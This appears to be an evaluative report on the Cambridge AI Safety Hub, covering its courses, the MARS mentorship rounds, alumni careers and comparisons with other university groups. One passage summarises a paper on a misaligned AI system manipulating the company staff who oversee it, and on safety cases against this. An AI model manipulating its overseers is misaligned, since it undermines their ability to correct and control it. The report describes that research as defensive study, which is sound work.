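CAISH was already running courses and a research programme when Open Philanthropy made the operating grant in November 2024. The hub continued to advertise papers and careers from those earlier years, which the grant could not have paid for.

### Courses and meetings

The AI Safety Policy Fellowship of early 2024 was a six-week reading group. Cohorts of five to eight people met weekly in the Meridian office to discuss subjects such as explosive economic growth caused by AI, how to stop dangerous AI from spreading, and how governments could control access to computing power. In its call for facilitators, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub offered dinner and pay for two hours a week, and asked for people who knew the material well enough to answer questions.

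Earlier participants were Cambridge undergraduates and graduate students, including lawyers, economists and people taking master's degrees in AI ethics or technology policy. The fellowship may have changed more for an economist new to AI policy than for someone taking a master's in AI ethics, who would probably have read about the subject anyway. The 2024 round ended about eight months before the operating grant, so the facilitators' pay came from other money.

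The Fast Track ran in February and March 2025, after the grant. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track* describes it as a six-week course of in-person workshops that took three to five hours a week. Participants started with one to three introductory workshops and some assignments. Those who did the assignments well enough could choose from more advanced workshops, and had to attend at least four to complete the course. Some of these involved programming and others dealt with policy. One question in the course was whether sanctions on the chip industry would make an AI race between major powers better or worse. The hub invited applications for the "next batch", so it may have run the course before.

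The filter after the introductory workshops makes the results harder to judge. People who finish their assignments are usually keener than people who don't, and more of them would probably have gone into AI safety without the course. The hub's page has no figures for how many people applied, got through the filter or finished.

The students' union directory entry for the Cambridge AI Safety Hub also lists regular paper discussions with guest researchers from DeepMind, Cambridge and elsewhere. During one Lent term, the hub opened its office on Wednesday afternoons to anyone with an AI project, which could be research, a startup idea or a plan to read a few papers. It offered up to £2,000 in prizes for the best projects. The researcher Edward Young gave lectures on large language models at the Engineering Department in partnership with the hub, according to *Edward Young*, a profile from the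 university's Centre for Science and Policy. It is unclear whether the Wednesday sessions and the lectures came before or after the grant.

In April 2025 CAISH and Meridian held a Visiting Researcher Programme for about 30 people who already knew the field. Participants were to form teams and spend a week writing proposals for Open Philanthropy's $40 million call for AI safety research, which closed three days later. Open Philanthropy was therefore partly funding an organisation that helped people apply for its grants.

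A staff member of MATS, a larger AI safety research fellowship, doubted that better proposals were what people needed. He wrote that MATS alumni worried more about coding skills and publications, and that 81% of those who applied for research grants or similar contract work already got them. An organiser replied on Meridian's behalf that other researchers had wanted help with proposals. She also hoped the week would introduce people who would not otherwise have met. The organisers had put the week together quickly with existing funding, which could have been the hub's grant, Meridian's or both.

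### MARS

The hub's research programme, MARS, puts students and early-career researchers into small teams, each with a mentor who brings a project. It had five rounds up to the summer of 2026.

| Round | Dates | Applications closed |
|---|---|---|
| First | Began before June 2024 | Unknown |
| MARS 2.0 | January to April 2025 | 24 November 2024 |
| MARS 3.0 | July to September 2025 | 18 May 2025 |
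| MARS 4.0 | December 2025 to February 2026 | 1 October 2025 |
| MARS V | July to September or October 2026 | 3 May 2026 |

The evidence for the first round is a research paper published in June 2024, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its acknowledgements credit MARS with bringing some of the authors together and paying for computing and in-person research sprints. This work predates the operating grant. MARS may have grown out of the 2023 Cambridge AI Safety Labs, which had a similar format, but this is a guess.

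The second round was mainly for people in Britain, especially around Cambridge, Oxford and London, according to Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 2.0*. Applications closed in the month Open Philanthropy recommended the grant, so the hub had probably already planned the round, though the grant may well have paid for some of it.

Selection has two stages. Applicants fill in a general form, and the hub asks some of them to take a coding test or do a written assignment. Those who pass then apply to particular mentors, who can set further tests and who choose their own teams. In the fourth round, the second stage could take up to two hours per mentor, according to Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 4.0 Participant Application*. The hub encouraged mentors to withdraw if they found no one they wanted to work with.

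Each round starts with a week together, usually in Cambridge, with free accommodation and help with travel. The teams then work remotely for around ten weeks and meet their mentor weekly. Participants are unpaid and work 8 to 15 hours a week, sometimes more. Over ten weeks that comes to 80 to 150 hours each, or two to four weeks of full-time work, which is not much time to learn a subject and produce a paper.

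In the July 2025 round, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub paid mentors $30 an hour and expected about ten hours from them in the first week, then a weekly meeting. If those meetings lasted an hour, a mentor would have cost about $600 for the whole project, plus up to about $400 for travel under the terms in the hub's *MARS 3.0 Mentor Application*. Experienced AI researchers can earn far more than $30 an hour, so most who mentored presumably did so because they wanted help with their research or liked teaching.

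The programme gradually became less tied to Cambridge and to students. For the July 2025 round, the hub wanted more working professionals, especially in cybersecurity and hardware. It told applicants in its *MARS 3.0 Participant Application* that being based in Britain or Europe would make little difference to their chances. The December round followed much the same format, and the hub told mentors in its *MARS 4.0 Mentor Application* to expect both students and early- or mid-career professionals.

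By 2026 Mentorship for Alignment Research Students had become Mentorship for Alignment Researchers. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub offered more than 20 projects that year and advertised them to mathematicians at Oxford. One project used category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, to model how agents reason about each other. The hub also wrote to economics students at Columbia, suggesting a project on measuring risk aversion, and to computer scientists at the University of Southern California (Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *[UG/MS/PhD] Summer Research Fellowship for Computer Science Students* (2026)).

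Computer scientists at Purdue, in Indiana, got a similar message. One of the projects offered was on whether language models can predict facts about their own neurons. The hub promised to cover airfare, lodging, meals and visa costs, according to its *Invitation to apply for the Mentorship for Alignment Researchers* (2026). The hub told the Purdue students that the in-person week would be in Cambridge, and the Oxford students that it would be in Oxford. There were two possible weeks in July, so it may have used both cities.

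Each team also had at least $2,000 to spend on computing, according to *MARS V* (2026), an events listing from Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker. For 20 teams, that is at least $40,000, more than a tenth of what the hub was probably awarded in total under the operating grant. It is unknown whether that grant was still paying out by then. The listing also includes a sixth round planned for December 2026.

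The hub's announcements do not give the number of participants in any round. In 2026 the teams had two to four members, so 20 teams would have meant 40 to 80 people. Many of them may never have studied in Cambridge. Results from the later rounds are therefore poor evidence about what the hub did for the university's own students.

### Papers

In 2025, when advertising the July round, the hub said that earlier MARS participants had published at the major machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, the language processing conference EMNLP, and ControlConf, a conference on controlling untrusted AI systems. It did not say how many papers they had published, or whether the papers were in the main conferences or in smaller attached workshops.

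The operating grant probably came too late to pay for most of this work. The last NeurIPS before applications for the July round closed in May 2025 was in December 2024, a month after the grant, so any NeurIPS paper had appeared by then. The hub was already claiming publication at EMNLP when it recruited for the second round. Work paid for by the grant could therefore have appeared only at ICML or ControlConf.

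*Compact Proofs* was accepted by NeurIPS in 2024, so it may well be the paper behind that part of the claim. The researchers asked whether mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its answers, could help them prove how accurate a model is. They trained small models to pick the largest of several numbers and tried 102 ways of proving a minimum level of accuracy.

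Checking every possible input gives the model's exact accuracy, but the proof is very long. Someone who understands the model can skip many cases. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding, and a more faithful account of the model gave a stronger guarantee. But small errors with no clear pattern added up as the proofs got shorter, which would be a serious problem for larger models.

MARS can take only part of the credit. According to the acknowledgements, the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, funded the project and made it "possible at all". The researcher Paul Christiano gave initial support and advice throughout, and two other organisations hosted some of the authors. Introducing the right people to each other may still have been decisive, but the value of that contribution is hard to measure.

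The best-documented result from after the grant is *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, a conceptual paper that MARS supported and that came out in July 2025, three months after the second round. It examines what could happen if an AI system inside an AI company tried to manipulate the staff overseeing it. Its main contribution is a plan for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A company could argue that the system is incapable of manipulating its staff, that safeguards would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to try. The paper sets out what evidence each argument would need, though how useful this is depends on whether companies adopt it.

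Four people wrote the paper, and two others came up with and guided the project. One of the writers, credited as LL, is very probably Lindley Lentati, who by 2026 was offering a MARS project on detecting attempts to get around a model's safeguards. If so, at least one participant stayed in the field and was training others a year later.

### Careers

The hub wrote on its Fast Track page that people from its network had gone on to work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It was recruiting for a course in early 2025, a few months after the operating grant, so nearly all of those people must have taken part before the grant.

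The hub also did not say how many alumni it had or who counted as one. An alumnus could be someone who wrote a paper through MARS or someone who came to a few discussions. When hiring in early 2025, the hub said it had built "one of the UK's most active AI safety talent pipelines", again without giving figures.

The few careers that can be traced are encouraging but hard to attribute to the hub. Zach Liu ran its student committee for a couple of years and took part in MARS and in ARENA, an engineer training programme. In 2026 he became a fellow of ERA, which runs the summer research fellowship in Cambridge, according to ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*. Open Philanthropy had funded the hub, ARENA and ERA. Each could reasonably list him as a success, so a funder that added up their lists would count him three times.

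Groups at different universities could also count the same student in their results. Durham AI Safety, a student group, lists among its results members who went on to study AI ethics at Cambridge, and the hub's policy fellowship included AI ethics students.

Sambhav Maheshwari was a co-director of the hub and ran MARS, and now works on AI security at IAPS, a think tank, according to IAPS's *Sambhav Maheshwari*. The hub employed him rather than teaching him, but running a group may be one of the better ways into the field.

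### The difference the hub made

MARS chooses people who can pass a coding test and persuade an experienced researcher to take them on, and they were likely to do well without the programme. The hub described MARS as closest in format and type of applicant to SPAR, another mentorship programme, and said the main difference was the in-person week. For a participant who could have joined SPAR instead, MARS may have added little more than that week and a different mentor.

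The hub could roughly estimate the effect of MARS by comparing participants with applicants who passed the first stage but whom no mentor chose. It presumably has those applicants' email addresses, so it could ask what they did next. The comparison would probably overstate the program's effect, because mentors would tend to choose the stronger applicants, but it would still be much better evidence than a list of well-known employers.

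Some larger programmes publish the share of participants who succeed, which the hub's figures do not show. LASR Labs, a full-time programme, says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. In a review of an extension of its 2024 programme, MATS reported that 75% of participants had published their results in some form and that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months. However, these figures have no comparison group, and both programmes select people who are already well qualified.

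In a 2025 survey, MATS asked its alumni what had helped them. Of 123 respondents, 32 mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV and 24 professional connections. Alumni chose whether to answer, so the survey probably overrepresents the successful ones. A stronger CV may also help alumni more than it helps the field. If a programme helps its alumni beat other good candidates to a fixed number of jobs, the field gains only the difference between the alumni and the people they beat. Comparing alumni with rejected applicants would not reveal this problem.

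University groups are a closer comparison for the hub's courses. Khire, yix and colleagues reported in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that more than 15 of the group's members had moved into paid fellowships or full-time jobs, in what they called an outlier year. The group had accepted more than 150 people onto its introductory courses. If everyone who moved into these roles had taken those courses, about one in ten participants would have done so, but some were probably organisers or older members.

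Almost everyone at the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative who won a competitive fellowship or seemed likely to stay in the field had shown an interest early on. The organisers concluded that groups should spend their time on a few very motivated people. That may be good advice, but the early interest also suggests that some of those people would have entered the field without the group. The group more plausibly made a difference to one member who became an organiser after a dinner "on a random Tuesday night", then won a fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR, which evaluates AI models.

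The Georgia Tech group was unusually open about what failed. Of about 40 people who joined its self-study groups for technical skills, only two still work with the group. The organisers mentored six research projects themselves and expected only two to produce anything publishable, mainly because everyone was short of time. MARS has more experienced mentors and dedicated research managers, so it should do better, but its participants also work part-time around their studies or jobs.

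The results from the University of British Columbia (UBC) were more modest. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* reports that Lucy and Josh had hoped to get one to three students excited about AI safety, and that about 50 took part in their programmes in the first year. They know of about seven former participants who now work in the field, and they think the group helped bring at least some of them into it. Josh had expected more, because he believed students gave their careers so little thought that strong arguments about AI risk would change many of their plans.

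At the first and last sessions of the introductory course, participants rated how much they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 to 3.69, and the median stayed at 3.5. The small rise in the average may not reflect any change in people's intentions, because 22 people answered the first time and only 16 the second. If the six missing people had averaged about 2.7 at the start, the average would have risen by the same amount even if nobody had changed their answer.

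Josh thought one reason might be that careers in AI safety seemed out of reach. UBC lacked academics interested in the subject, and the city had no significant AI safety organisations. Cambridge has both, so the hub's students probably found it easier to act on their interest. But those advantages also gave them other ways into the field, so the hub could have had more successful alumni than UBC and still made less difference to each of them.
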